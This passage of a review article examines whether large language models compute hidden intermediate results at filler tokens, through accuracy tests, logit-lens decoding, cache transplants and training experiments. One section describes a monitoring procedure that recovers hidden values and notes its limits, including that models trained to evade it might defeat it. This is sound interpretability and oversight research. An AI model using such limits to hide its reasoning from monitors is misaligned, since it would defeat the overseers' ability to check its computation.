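The ranking of filler types with ten examples is somewhat uncertain. With 100 filler tokens, the gains of the 17 types had a standard deviation of 5.2 points without examples but only 1.2 points with ten. Chance alone could produce much of a spread that small in tests of 1,000 problems. The reversal is more reliable than the exact ranking, because random errors would not tend to put the worst types in one test at the top of another.

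Because of this dependence, a test with a single type of filler can miss a gain. In the table of models above, where the filler is counting, Qwen3-235B shows no benefit on multiplication, but several other types help it in the same kind of prompt. On the task of counting variables, all 17 types helped, with a list of animals among the better ones and Fibonacci numbers among the weaker ones. When Baherwani and colleagues used 50 tokens of animals followed by 50 of Fibonacci numbers, most of the benefit of the animals remained. In the opposite order, the mixture did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. The start of the filler therefore seems to matter more than the end.

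Brauer and colleagues compared ordered filler with scrambled versions of the same tokens. When DeepSeek V3 had to add a given number to a recalled fact, dots, counting and the alphabet each raised its accuracy from 54% to about 72%. With scrambled numbers or letters, its accuracy was about ten points lower, but still higher than without filler. Kimi K2.5 also did about ten points worse with scrambled filler. The loss must come from the order of the tokens, since nothing else changed. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the content of filler does not matter as long as the sequence does not disrupt the model. Random numbers helped Qwen3-235B in prompts with ten examples, so what counts as disruptive must vary between models or prompts.

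Filler changed the accuracy of Qwen3.5-397B the most. With ten examples and no filler, the model got 90.6% of the multiplication problems right on Baherwani and colleagues' machines. The table shows how some fillers affected that score.

| Filler | Change in accuracy, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Fibonacci numbers | +1.5 |
| Dots | +1.4 |
| Counting | −1.4 |
| Prime numbers | −10.0 |
| Random numbers | −16.0 |
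| The word "pause" | −78.9 |
| Lorem ipsum | −89.9 |
| Animals | −90.6 |

After a list of animals, the model's multiplication score fell to zero because it produced very long outputs instead of short answers, not because it lost the ability to multiply. Filler in which only a quarter of the tokens were animals had the same effect, and the outputs became so long that the server timed out. Accuracy depends on giving the right answer in the right format, and filler can affect either.

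The way a model is run can affect its accuracy more than filler does. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% on the same multiplication problems without filler when run through OpenRouter, nearly nine points higher than on the researchers' own machines. Baherwani and colleagues therefore compare each model with itself and do not rank the models.

### Following a second rule

Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler helps a model follow a rule that depends on an answer it has not given. In the system prompt, they instructed the model to reply "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product met a certain condition. In the easiest version, the product had to be odd. Without filler, Opus 4.5 replied "N/A" to 33.5% of the problems with an odd product. With a count to 100 as filler, it did so for 44.5%, and its accuracy on the other multiplication problems did not fall.

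Filler produced no significant gain on the two harder conditions. Opus 4.5 scored 8.7% without filler and 10.0% with it at recognising products that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. It scored about 1% at best on the hardest condition, which depended on the remainder when four times the product is divided by 7.

The result for odd products requires less hidden calculation than multiplying would. A product is odd exactly when both factors are odd, so the model can just check the last digit of each factor. The experiment still shows that filler can help a model take a second instruction into account while it works on the main task.

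Qwen3-235B showed a larger but less convincing effect. Without filler, it never replied "N/A". When it wrote a count itself before answering, it replied "N/A" for 98.8% of the odd products, but its accuracy on the other problems fell from 69.4% to 52.1%. The jump from never to nearly always looks more like the model starting to follow an instruction it had ignored than getting better at a calculation.

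### Small models on multiple-choice tests

In most of the studies so far, capable models gained the most, but Jang and colleagues report the opposite. They tested five models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, and ARC, a set of school science questions. The smallest model, SmolLM2, had the largest gain, at 12.4 points. They concluded that the smallest models gain most because filler makes up for their limited capacity.

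That figure is for the best of several fillers and lengths. The table shows accuracy without filler and with a fixed filler of 64 spaces before "Answer:".

| Model | MMLU | ARC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 40.6% → 43.9% | 42.7% → 53.0% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 60.0% → 57.0% | 74.9% → 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65.0% → 67.0% | 78.6% → 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 78.7% → 78.2% | 92.2% → 92.2% |
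| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 82.5% → 82.7% | 95.2% → 95.1% |

With this filler, only SmolLM2's results support the claim about small models. Gemma 3, the second smallest, got worse on both tests. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 0.17 points on ARC with 16 spaces, but that is only two questions out of 1,172. With several thousand spaces, most models' accuracy fell to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

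SmolLM2's gain of ten points on ARC is too large to be chance, but it may not reflect extra computation. Jang and colleagues gave no solved examples, so the filler could have changed how the model interpreted the prompt. They also took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. Small models often favour one letter whatever the question is, and anything that weakens this bias will raise accuracy. Half of SmolLM2's gain already appears with 16 spaces, which fits any of these explanations.

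Their main evidence for computation comes from attention maps, which show how strongly each position reads from the others. In some examples, filler positions read from important words in the question and from the correct option. This shows that the information could reach those positions, but not that the model used it to answer.

Prompt sensitivity seems the more likely explanation for SmolLM2's gain, because much larger models such as GPT-4o gained nothing from filler in Greenblatt's tests, where worked examples had already made the format clear. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) also reports that models fine-tuned in the usual way do not use filler. Nobody has checked how often SmolLM2 chooses each letter with and without filler, or whether its accuracy still rises when the spaces come before the question, where they cannot help the model work on it. If accuracy still rose by ten points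 in that second test, extra computation about the question could not be the cause.

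## What the network does at the filler positions

Researchers can read or change the vectors inside open-weight models as well as measure their accuracy. Brauer and colleagues did this with DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and Baherwani and colleagues did it with Qwen3-235B. The two groups' results suggest different causes of the accuracy gain.

### From the question through the dots to the answer

An attention head divides its attention among all the positions it can read, in shares that add up to 100%. Brauer and colleagues measured how much of the answer position's attention goes to each part of the prompt in DeepSeek V3, using questions that require adding a given number to a recalled fact. With or without filler, 70% to 90% goes to the instructions and the solved examples, which leaves about 20% for everything else.

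Without filler, the answer position's attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40 of 61. With filler, it drops to 3–4% at the same layer, while the filler receives 13% with 10 dots and 18% with 100. In the middle layers, 5–12% of the dots' attention goes to the question. Later dots also attend to earlier ones. Much of the information that the answer position gets directly from the question without filler could therefore reach it through the dots instead.

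Attention shares alone don't prove this. Because the shares must add up to 100%, any extra token takes some attention from the others. Transformers also often direct surplus attention to tokens that carry no useful information, which researchers call attention sinks. Ruling out these explanations requires knowing what the vectors at the dots contain and whether the answer depends on it.

### Tungsten plus carbon

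In one test question, the model has to recall the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6) and add them to get 80.

Brauer and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to find these numbers inside the network. It applies the model's last step to a vector from an earlier layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. If "74" scores higher than any other number, the vector probably represents 74. *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) had already applied the method to a small transformer trained to solve 3SUM with filler.

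DeepSeek V3 answered 244 of 1,000 such questions correctly with ten filler dots. For those 244 questions, the table shows the position and layer at which the lens most often ranked each value above all other numbers.

| Value | Position | Layer | Share of questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First atomic number | the label "Filler:" before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second atomic number | one of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
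| Sum | the answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The first atomic number appears at the start of the filler, the second further along, and their sum at the end. The two atomic numbers peak at almost the same layer, and the sum peaks eight or nine layers later. One would expect this pattern if the network recalls both numbers in parallel and then adds them.

The layout is similar from question to question, so the network seems to use position to divide work among identical dots, as the small model trained on 3SUM had to. Kimi K2 shows the same general pattern, as does DeepSeek V3 with counting filler or 50 dots. Most of these analyses used compressed copies of the models, which store most weights in four bits each. In a less compressed copy of DeepSeek V3, the second number peaked four positions later, but the pattern otherwise matched. With a different lens, which estimates how a change in a vector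 would affect the later layers, all three values appeared at the same positions and layers.

Without filler, the sum is also easy to read at the answer position when the model is right. The two atomic numbers are harder to read and don't appear at clearly separate positions. Filler may therefore help by giving each recalled number its own position, if two numbers held at the same position tend to interfere with each other, but nobody has tested this explanation.

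### Both facts, no sum

When DeepSeek V3 gets the question wrong, both atomic numbers are usually still present at the filler positions, but the correct sum is missing. Brauer and colleagues combined the lens readings from all filler positions and looked at the two highest-scoring numbers. The correct sum was one of them for 21.7% of the questions the model answered correctly and 2.0% of those it got wrong. For Kimi K2, the figures were 11.2% and 0.7%.

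The two atomic numbers were both in the top two for 55.4% of DeepSeek V3's wrong answers, compared with 34.0% of its right ones. This is probably because the sum takes one of the top two places when it is present.

Part of the difference between right and wrong answers comes from the method. In the last layers at the answer position, the lens's output is very close to the model's output, so the correct sum has to appear there when the answer is right and not when it is wrong. The difference at the filler positions is more informative, but it doesn't show whether the network failed to add the numbers or added them incorrectly. The correct sum would also be missing if the network had computed 82.

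When the model has to give a letter of a capital city's name, some errors probably come earlier, from failing to recall the city. The name was among the top two decoded words for 58.3% of DeepSeek V3's right answers and 47.9% of its wrong ones. For Kimi K2, the figures were 57.5% and 41.6%.

### Filler compared with written steps

Solving the systems of equations requires calculating a series of values, each from the one before, so these problems show whether filler works like a written chain of thought.

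Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to 500 of these problems in three formats:

- Without filler, the values appear at the answer position, with the early ones in lower layers and the answer in higher ones.
- With 25 dots, the values appear in the same order from lower to higher layers, but spread across the dots.
- With written reasoning, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it.

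The pattern with filler looks more like the model's usual single pass, spread over more positions, than like a written derivation. This fits the theory that filler adds width but not depth. The comparison is visual and covers one task, so it doesn't show that the network uses different procedures with filler and with written reasoning.

DeepSeek V3's computation at the dots also depends on the question. It represents recalled facts there in one task and newly calculated values in another. A fixed routine could have the same effect, so this doesn't show that the model decides what to compute, as Greenblatt suggested.

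### Moving one question's dots into another

The logit lens shows which information is present, but not whether the network uses it. Brauer and colleagues test this with cache transplants, in which they copy the keys and values at the dots from the run for one question (the donor) into the run for another (the target).

Suppose the target question asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128), and the donor question asks for the atomic number of silicon plus 93 (14 + 93 = 107). If the network uses the vectors at the dots, the transplant should make the answer 107 more likely.

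Across 500 such pairs, with 100 dots as filler, the donor's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th place in DeepSeek V3's ranking of possible next tokens. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of all cases, and in 22% of those where it had answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly. The effect grew with the length of the filler. Most transplants did not make the model produce the donor's answer, which is unsurprising because it still had access to the original question.

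Transplants also affected the systems of equations, where the model calculates the intermediate values instead of recalling them. Across 409 pairs, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. The model's answer changed in about 35% of cases but became the donor's answer in only 6%, so the transplant more often disrupted the calculation than replaced it.

In the most precise version of the experiment, Brauer and colleagues transplanted only some of the filler positions. They used pairs of questions that differ in one element, such as tungsten plus carbon and iron plus carbon. With 50 dots, the filler took up 53 positions. Using the lens, they found the first number at 12 of these positions in more than 15% of the questions, and the second number at 16 positions. The table shows how many places the donor's answer rose and how often the model gave that answer.

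| Positions transplanted | First number: places gained | Donor's answer given | Second number: places gained | Donor's answer given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 53 | 70 | 7.4% | 58 | 2.8% |
| Those where the lens finds the number | 65 | 4.4% | 49 | 1.1% |
| All the others | 12 | 0.0% | 12 | 0.2% |

Most of the effect comes from the 12 positions where the first number appears in the lens output, and the other 41 contribute little. The numbers that appear there therefore affect the answer, so the dots are not just attention sinks.

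These experiments don't show that the vectors at the dots cause the higher accuracy. The network might use filler for work it could have done just as well at the answer position. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 still correctly answers more than half of the two-fact questions it gets right with filler. Testing whether the vectors cause the gain would require removing their content and checking whether accuracy falls back to its level without filler.

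*The Temporal Residual* reports a test of this kind on a different kind of network, which carries a state from one token to the next. After training with filler, extra tokens raised accuracy by 10 points, and setting the carried state to zero removed the gain. DeepSeek V3 has no carried state, so the result does not settle the question for ordinary transformers.

### Finding the hidden values without knowing them

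In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which numbers to look for. Someone who monitors a model usually would not. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a procedure that needs no training and no correct answers:

1. It records the vector at every layer and filler position.
2. It applies the logit lens in the second half of the layers. From each token's probability, it subtracts that token's average over all questions, which reduces the scores of tokens that appear whatever the question is.
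3. It adds up the scores across layers and positions and keeps the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
4. It gives this list to another language model, the judge, which infers what the first model was working on.

The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They did not see the question or the model's answer, but they were told whether to look for one number, two numbers or a name.

One list begins with the Chinese character for boron, followed by tokens that include "Neptune", "93", "5", "Np", "Californ" and "uranium". Boron is element 5 and neptunium (Np) is element 93, so the question was evidently about these two. "Californ" is the beginning of "californium", which is element 98, the sum of the two numbers.

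The next table shows how often the procedure found the intermediate result in questions the model answered correctly. Where the intermediate result was two atomic numbers, the procedure had to find both.

| Task | Model | In the top two tokens | In Sonnet's top two guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a given number to a recalled fact | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Add two recalled atomic numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
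| Add two recalled atomic numbers | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Give one letter of a recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Give one letter of a recalled name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Solve a system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

With the judge, recovery ranges from 82% to 94%. The procedure also works on Kimi K2.5 without a judge, where both atomic numbers were in the top two for 80.6% of the correct answers.

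To check whether the judge was capable enough to guess well without much help from the list, Brauer and colleagues gave it the list from a different question on the same task. Its success rate fell to about 1% or less on most tasks, so its guesses depend on information about the particular question.

Two further controls used the questions about atomic numbers. When the list given to the judge had only numbers, with element names and other words removed, its success rate on DeepSeek V3 fell from 82.3% to 36.4%, about the same as taking the top two numbers. When the list kept its words but had random numbers in place of the two correct ones, the judge succeeded in 39.2% of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 28.2% for Kimi K2.

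Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects numbers from the list rather than generating them. That seems too strong, because in the second control the judge often named both numbers when neither was in the list, so it must have worked them out from the element names. Those names also come from the model's internal vectors, so the judge's answers still carry information about the hidden computation, but the 82.3% partly measures the judge's knowledge of chemistry. The judge adds almost nothing in the systems of equations, which have arbitrary variable names and random numbers.

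When the procedure doesn't find the expected value, it usually finds another value from the same calculation. In 45% of cases with the systems of equations, the top number was not the middle value of the chain. In two-thirds of these, it was the next value.

These tasks suit this kind of monitoring because every intermediate result is a number or a name that the model's vocabulary can express. An intention to deceive has no single token, although a judge might infer it from related words. The lens also misses anything the network represents in directions unrelated to its vocabulary. None of the models in these experiments was trained to evade monitoring, so the recovery rates may not apply to one that was. Outside researchers also can't use the procedure on closed models such as Claude, Gemini or GPT.

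### Animals and Fibonacci numbers in Qwen3-235B

The evidence from Qwen3-235B is harder to interpret. When the model counts variables in code, filler text listing animals raises its accuracy more than Fibonacci numbers do. Baherwani and colleagues used this difference to study where in the network the benefit arises.

They ran the model on a problem with animals as filler and saved the vectors at all filler positions in one of its 94 layers. They then ran it on the same problem with Fibonacci numbers as filler and replaced the vectors at the filler positions in that layer with the saved ones, a technique called activation patching. If accuracy rises to the level reached with animals, the patch has recovered 100% of the accuracy gap between the two fillers.

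| Layer patched | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the gap recovered | 95% | 93% | 111% | 114% | 79% | 54% | 40% | −13% |

Patches in the first 30 or so layers recover over 90% of the gap, and Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in early layers. But the result at layer 0 was almost certain in advance, because the vectors there represent little more than the tokens themselves. Patching them is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animals in the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that the early vectors may only steer later computation, without containing any useful intermediate result.

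A patch at layer 30 closes the whole gap, although it leaves everything below that layer unchanged. The effect declines after that, and a patch at layer 70 makes no useful difference, even though it changes what the answer position can read from the filler above that layer. The answer position must therefore take in whatever makes animals the better filler mainly between layers 30 and 70. In DeepSeek V3, attention shifts to the dots at layer 40 of 61, which is a similar part of the network.

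Baherwani and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from the average of the vectors over the filler positions. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. At layer 75, the probe was right 70.0% of the time with animals, 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0% without filler. The reported percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 150, so each probably has a standard error of about four points. The advantage of animals is probably still real, because it appears at every layer tested from 15 upwards.

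The probes suggest that the filler positions hold information about the answer to each problem, and more of it when the filler is a list of animals. However, the network doesn't necessarily use everything a probe can extract. Unlike the KV-cache transplants, the patches used vectors from the same problem, so they could not test whether problem-specific information affects the answer.

### A gain without access to the question

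The table shows the results of the test in which Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from reading anything before them. The answer position could still read both the question and the filler. The task was four-digit multiplication without solved examples, and the filler was a count.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No filler | 57.3% |
| Filler that can read the question | 60.9% |
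| Filler that cannot read anything before it | 60.7% |

The gain was almost the same whether or not the filler positions could attend to the question, so computation about the question at those positions cannot explain it. The filler text is the same for every problem, so if its positions can attend only to each other, the network computes the same vectors there for 4,721 × 3,908 as for any other problem. The answer position can attend to these vectors, but they contain no information about the numbers being multiplied.

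A gain of 3.6 points on 1,000 problems is not far above what chance could produce. But in another set of runs, accuracy was 41.8% without filler, 47.2% with it and 48.8% with access blocked. The lower baseline suggests that the set-up differed, but filler again raised accuracy even with access blocked. It also did so in a prompt with ten solved examples and random numbers as filler, where the three figures were 64.3%, 66.4% and 68.4%.

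The same vectors can still affect the answer in every problem. They may act as a signal to reply with only a number, or work through the changes in attention and position that Baherwani and colleagues mention, but their experiments do not identify the cause.

They found no single attention path that explains the benefit of filler across the cases they tested. When the filler was a count and the prompt had no solved examples, blocking the filler positions from attending to each other lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, while blocking them from attending to the question lowered it by 0.9. When the filler was random numbers and the prompt had ten solved examples, blocking attention to the examples lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and blocking attention to the question did not lower it. Differences this small could all be due to chance.

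### Do meaningless tokens shift the activations?

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, proposed a mechanism that needs no computation at the extra positions. They put a row of slashes or similar tokens between the system prompt and the question and tested models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on math problems. Accuracy rose slightly, for example from 72.3% to 74.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

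Their explanation starts from the fact that attention shares add up to 100%. Suppose the slashes receive 10% of a later token's attention in the first layer. The other tokens then keep 90% of their former influence, and the slashes contribute a vector that is almost the same each time because they are all alike. In general,

new output = λ × old output + *b*

where λ is slightly below 1 and *b* is a nearly constant vector. The slashes therefore rescale and shift the vectors of the meaningful tokens without adding any information about the problem.

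The next part of the layer passes these vectors through a function that leaves many values, called activations, close to zero. Shi and colleagues found that after the shift, fewer activations are near zero and more are large. They suggest this helps because digits, operators and conjunctions, which matter for reasoning, have an especially high share of activations near zero.

To test the idea, they left out the slashes and directly pushed some of the near-zero activations in the first layer away from zero. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.4% to 73.4%, compared with 75.0% with slashes. For Llama 3.1 8B, it raised accuracy from 43.0% to 45.8%, compared with 44.9% with slashes.

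The evidence for this mechanism is weak. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's one-point gain amounts to five problems, and two small gains of similar size may have different causes. The theory also does not fully explain why the choice of token matters. Shi and colleagues tried strings of slashes and question marks of several lengths and reported the best result for each. Even at the best length, question marks lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy to 69.6%. Shi and colleagues say they do not know why different tokens have such different effects.

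In its original form, the account cannot explain the gains in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, even if it is right about the models that Shi and colleagues tested. It requires the question's tokens to attend to the meaningless tokens, so the meaningless tokens must come first. DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and Opus 4.5 gain only from filler placed after the question, where one-way attention prevents the filler from changing the question's vectors. The model also cannot process the question at slashes placed before it, so the gains that Shi and colleagues measured must have another source. Their models could write out their reasoning, so these are not answer-only results.

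With slashes at the end of the input, accuracy fell to zero because the model continued the row of slashes. The same problem arises when filler comes after "Answer:".

### Which account fits which model

For DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, the best explanation is that the network processes the question at the filler positions. The evidence is strongest for DeepSeek V3 on single recalled facts and on systems of equations, where filler produces large gains and transplants affect the answer. The two-fact questions show the network's internals most clearly, but DeepSeek V3 gains only three points on them, so they are weaker evidence about what causes the gain.

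Qwen3-235B probably benefits from filler in more than one way. On multiplication without solved examples, a constant effect that does not depend on the question explains the whole gain from counting. The formula from Shi and colleagues could describe part of this effect if applied to the answer position instead of the question. When the filler cannot attend to the question, the answer position attends to the same filler vectors in every problem, which would rescale and shift its attention output. Nobody has measured whether this happens or whether it would improve multiplication. On variable counting, the probes suggest that the filler positions hold information about the problem. Nobody has blocked the filler's access to the question on that task, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on this information.

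Opus 4.5 most likely resembles DeepSeek V3, though the evidence is only behavioural. Filler raises Opus 4.5's accuracy when it comes after the question but not before, and almost any filler text works. If the filler worked as a cue or by shifting activations, its wording would probably matter more.

Sensitivity to the form of the prompt is enough to explain the gains from slashes before the question, and probably also SmolLM2's gain from rows of spaces.

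Filler raises DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72% on problems that require adding a given number to a recalled fact. The attention mask that Baherwani and colleagues used on Qwen3-235B, which stops the dots from attending to the question, could provide the missing test of whether intermediate results at the dots cause this gain. If accuracy stayed near 72% with the mask, those results would not be the cause. If it fell back to about 54%, the gain would depend on information from the question reaching the dots.

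## Which training makes models use extra tokens

No developer has announced training a frontier model to use filler tokens for computation, yet many frontier models answer more accurately with them. This ability could come from greater size and general capability, from reinforcement learning on written reasoning, or from habits learned from ordinary text. Researchers have also tried to train it deliberately, and most of the successful attempts required the network to predict written intermediate steps at some stage.

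### The pattern across releases

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, the earliest model with a measurable gain is Claude Opus 3, from March 2024. The table lists some of the models Greenblatt tested on competition problems, ordered by their accuracy when the question appears once. The gain is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the question appears five times instead of once.

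| Model | Question once | Gain from repetition | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | −0.1 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 19.2% | +2.7 | 0.016 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | −0.1 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | +2.2 | 0.017 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 20.9% | +5.2 | below 0.001 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | −0.6 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 23.3% | +4.0 | below 0.001 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5% | +1.1 | 0.28 |
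| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | +4.0 | below 0.001 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% | +1.6 | 0.14 |

A model's accuracy in the plain format predicts whether it gains from extra tokens better than its release date does. All seven tested models that solve more than 30% of the problems in that format gain at least four points from repetition. Release date is a poor predictor because Sonnet 3.5, from 2024, clearly gains, while GPT-5.1, from late 2025, does not gain at all and GPT-5.2, released a month later, does.

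Greenblatt thinks models become able to use repetition at a fairly sharp threshold of capability. The ability to use filler seems to grow more smoothly and to level off at the same gain as repetition. Greenblatt has only repetition results for Opus 3 and the Sonnet models up to 3.7. Repetition may also help by letting the network reread the question, so these results don't show that models could already compute at filler tokens in 2024.

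### Size and general capability

General capability doesn't fully explain which models gain from extra tokens, because models with the same plain accuracy gain different amounts. Opus 3 and GPT-4o both solve 19.2% of the problems, but only Opus 3 gains. Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-5.1 both solve 20.9%, but their gains differ by almost six points. Greenblatt also notes that the threshold is only correlated with plain accuracy. The remaining differences must come from how Anthropic and OpenAI built or trained these models.

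Model size may explain why some models gain more from extra tokens than others. Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, solves more problems than Sonnet 3.5 but gains much less. The two older Haiku models also gain little or nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders can't check whether size could explain the results for GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Among open-weight models, large size is not enough, since Qwen 3 480B hardly gained in the tests by Brauer and colleagues.

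### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train many models to reason in writing. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the attempts that reach the right answer more likely. This could plausibly teach a model to keep working on a problem over many tokens, and the model might also do this when the tokens are filler.

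The evidence is mostly against the idea that reinforcement learning for chain of thought makes models use extra tokens. Sonnet 3.7, the first Claude model with a reasoning mode, gains slightly less from repetition than Sonnet 3.5. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 both gain from filler, and according to Brauer and colleagues neither has had this training, so it isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because GPT-5.1 and Haiku 4.5 can both reason at length but show no clear gain when they have to answer immediately.

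Learning to reason in writing may still help indirectly. Kimi K2.5, which was trained to do so, is better than Kimi K2 at adding recalled atomic numbers, but it doesn't seem to benefit more from filler, which raises both models' accuracy by eight or nine points. The result for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 also doesn't rule out all influence from reasoning models, because a model can learn from solutions that another model wrote.

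### Habits learned from ordinary text

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It favours computation that becomes useful later, even though ordinary text contains few long rows of dots. When the network gives the right next token a low probability, training adjusts the weights for their effect at the last position and at every earlier position that fed into the prediction. Suppose a web page states a problem, then has a heading, a user name and a date before the answer. A network that keeps computing the answer while processing those tokens will predict it better. The idea that pretraining teaches models to use extra tokens in this way is a conjecture, but it fits Pfau and colleagues' expectation that models might learn to use filler if ordinary text contained enough suitable problems.

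A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested, based only on anecdotes, that the ability could have a similar origin in training on tasks that use tools. By the reader's account, AI agents often overlook a bug at first and notice it much later, while reading or writing something else. If more text gives them more chances to notice, training on such tasks could favour models that keep thinking about a problem while they process unrelated text.

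Jang and colleagues tested OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, at many points during its training, using intermediate versions that its developers had released. They gave it school science questions from ARC, with and without 64 line breaks before "Answer:". The line breaks lowered accuracy during the first stage of pretraining, which covers about 5 trillion tokens. They began to raise it slightly only in the middle of the second stage, which makes up 5–10% of pretraining. Throughout instruction tuning, the later stage that turns the model into an assistant, accuracy was above 80% and about one point higher with the line breaks.

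Jang and colleagues conclude that models learn to use the extra space during pretraining. The data fit that conclusion but are limited. One percentage point on ARC is only about 12 questions. The 14 versions from instruction tuning answered the same questions and differ little from each other, so their agreement is little stronger evidence than a single result. Accuracy may have fallen early on because the line breaks interfered with the model's answers, and recovered later because the model learned to ignore them. The gain could also come from the form of the prompt, as it could with SmolLM2.

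*Attempting base model inference scaling with filler tokens* (2026) describes an attempt to train base models, which have only been pretrained, to use extra tokens. The author doubled every token in a text, so that "The quick brown" became "The The quick quick brown brown", and measured how well the model predicted the original tokens. Without further training, doubling made the predictions much worse. The author then fine-tuned four models on doubled web text with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Control models fine-tuned on the same text without doubling stayed at their original level, so the text itself had no effect.

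Fine-tuning removed most of the damage, but only a DeepSeek model did better than with normal text, and the gain was marginal. Rare symbols, Greek letters and words such as "wait" worked even worse than copies of the last token.

The author wondered whether LoRA was too weak or the training too short. Averaging over all words may also have hidden a gain, because most words in a news article are either easy to predict or impossible to predict however long one thinks. The average would barely change even if the extra positions helped with the occasional calculation. Testing a large base model on the questions from Brauer and colleagues, with filler both before and after the question, would better show whether pretraining alone is enough.

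### Pause tokens from the start of training

The first large attempt to train the ability is older than any of these measurements. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, added a new "pause" token to the vocabulary of two small models, with 1 billion and 130 million parameters. They trained each model from scratch on 200 billion tokens of web text and inserted pauses at random places, amounting to 10% of each sequence. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, was the usual one for predicting text,

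$-\sum_{k \notin S} \log p(t_{k+1} \mid t_1, \ldots, t_k)$

where *S* is the set of positions at which the next token is a pause. Leaving these out means that the model never learns to produce pauses, only to cope with them or use them. In fine-tuning, the second step, Goyal and colleagues put 10 or 50 pauses between each question and its answer. They compared this with models that had pauses in only one of the two steps or in neither.

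With pauses in both steps, the larger model beat its ordinary version on eight of nine tasks. Its score rose by 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage, and by up to 8 points on a test of common sense. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 7.5% to 8.5%, which means it solved about 13 more problems. The smaller model improved on six tasks.

When pauses were added only in fine-tuning, the larger model improved on about five tasks, though by less than with pauses in both stages, and it got worse on GSM8K. When they were added only in pretraining, it improved clearly on just two tasks. Most of the benefit therefore depends on including pauses in pretraining and also having them present when the model answers. These figures use the better of the two pause lengths for each task, which slightly overstates the pause models' performance.

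An ordinary pretrained model has learned from hundreds of billions of tokens to predict the next word immediately, and a short fine-tuning run may not be enough to change that. The models that now use filler must have learned to do so without any special tokens, from much more text and with many more parameters.

### Reinforcement learning with filler

Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen the ability in Qwen3-235B, which uses filler only in some settings. In each training step, the model attempted 32 multiplication problems 32 times each. It wrote filler of its own choice, then an answer, and received a reward of 1 for the exact product and 0 for anything else. The weight of each attempt in the update was

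$\hat{A} = \frac{R - \bar{R}}{\bar{R}}$

where *R* is its reward and $\bar{R}$ is the average over the 32 attempts at that problem. If 4 of the 32 attempts are right, $\bar{R}$ is 1/8, and each right attempt gets a weight of 7 and each wrong one −1. If 16 are right, the weights are 1 and −1. Rare successes therefore count most. A limit on how far the probability of any token could move in one update kept the training stable.

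The weights applied only to the answer, so training did not directly reward the filler text. Training could still change the model's computation at the filler positions, because the answer depends on the vectors there.

In 114 training steps, accuracy without filler or solved examples rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. After about 30 steps, the model wrote almost only lists of colours, fruits or the words of the NATO alphabet ("alpha bravo charlie"). Its choice of filler doesn't seem to depend on how much the filler helps. The NATO alphabet raised accuracy by 2.9 points before training but lowered it by 1.7 points afterwards.

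But training did not produce a lasting benefit from filler. On 10,000 test problems, the trained model scored 73.19% without filler, 73.62% with random numbers the researchers supplied, and 73.30% with random numbers it wrote itself. Neither difference from the no-filler score is statistically significant, and the test was large enough to easily detect a gain of two points.

The model did slightly better with filler when it had eight tries at each problem and needed only one right answer. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that filler lets the network consider several candidate answers at once. Their simpler explanation is that different filler leads to more varied answers, which makes at least one of the eight more likely to be right.

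The training may have failed because it rewarded any improvement in multiplication, whether or not the filler helped, and improving multiplication in general was evidently easier than learning to use the filler. Reinforcement learning also makes successful behaviour more frequent, so it has little to reinforce if the model rarely does useful computation at the filler positions. A model such as DeepSeek V3, which already does, might respond differently.

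### Why imitation has nothing to copy

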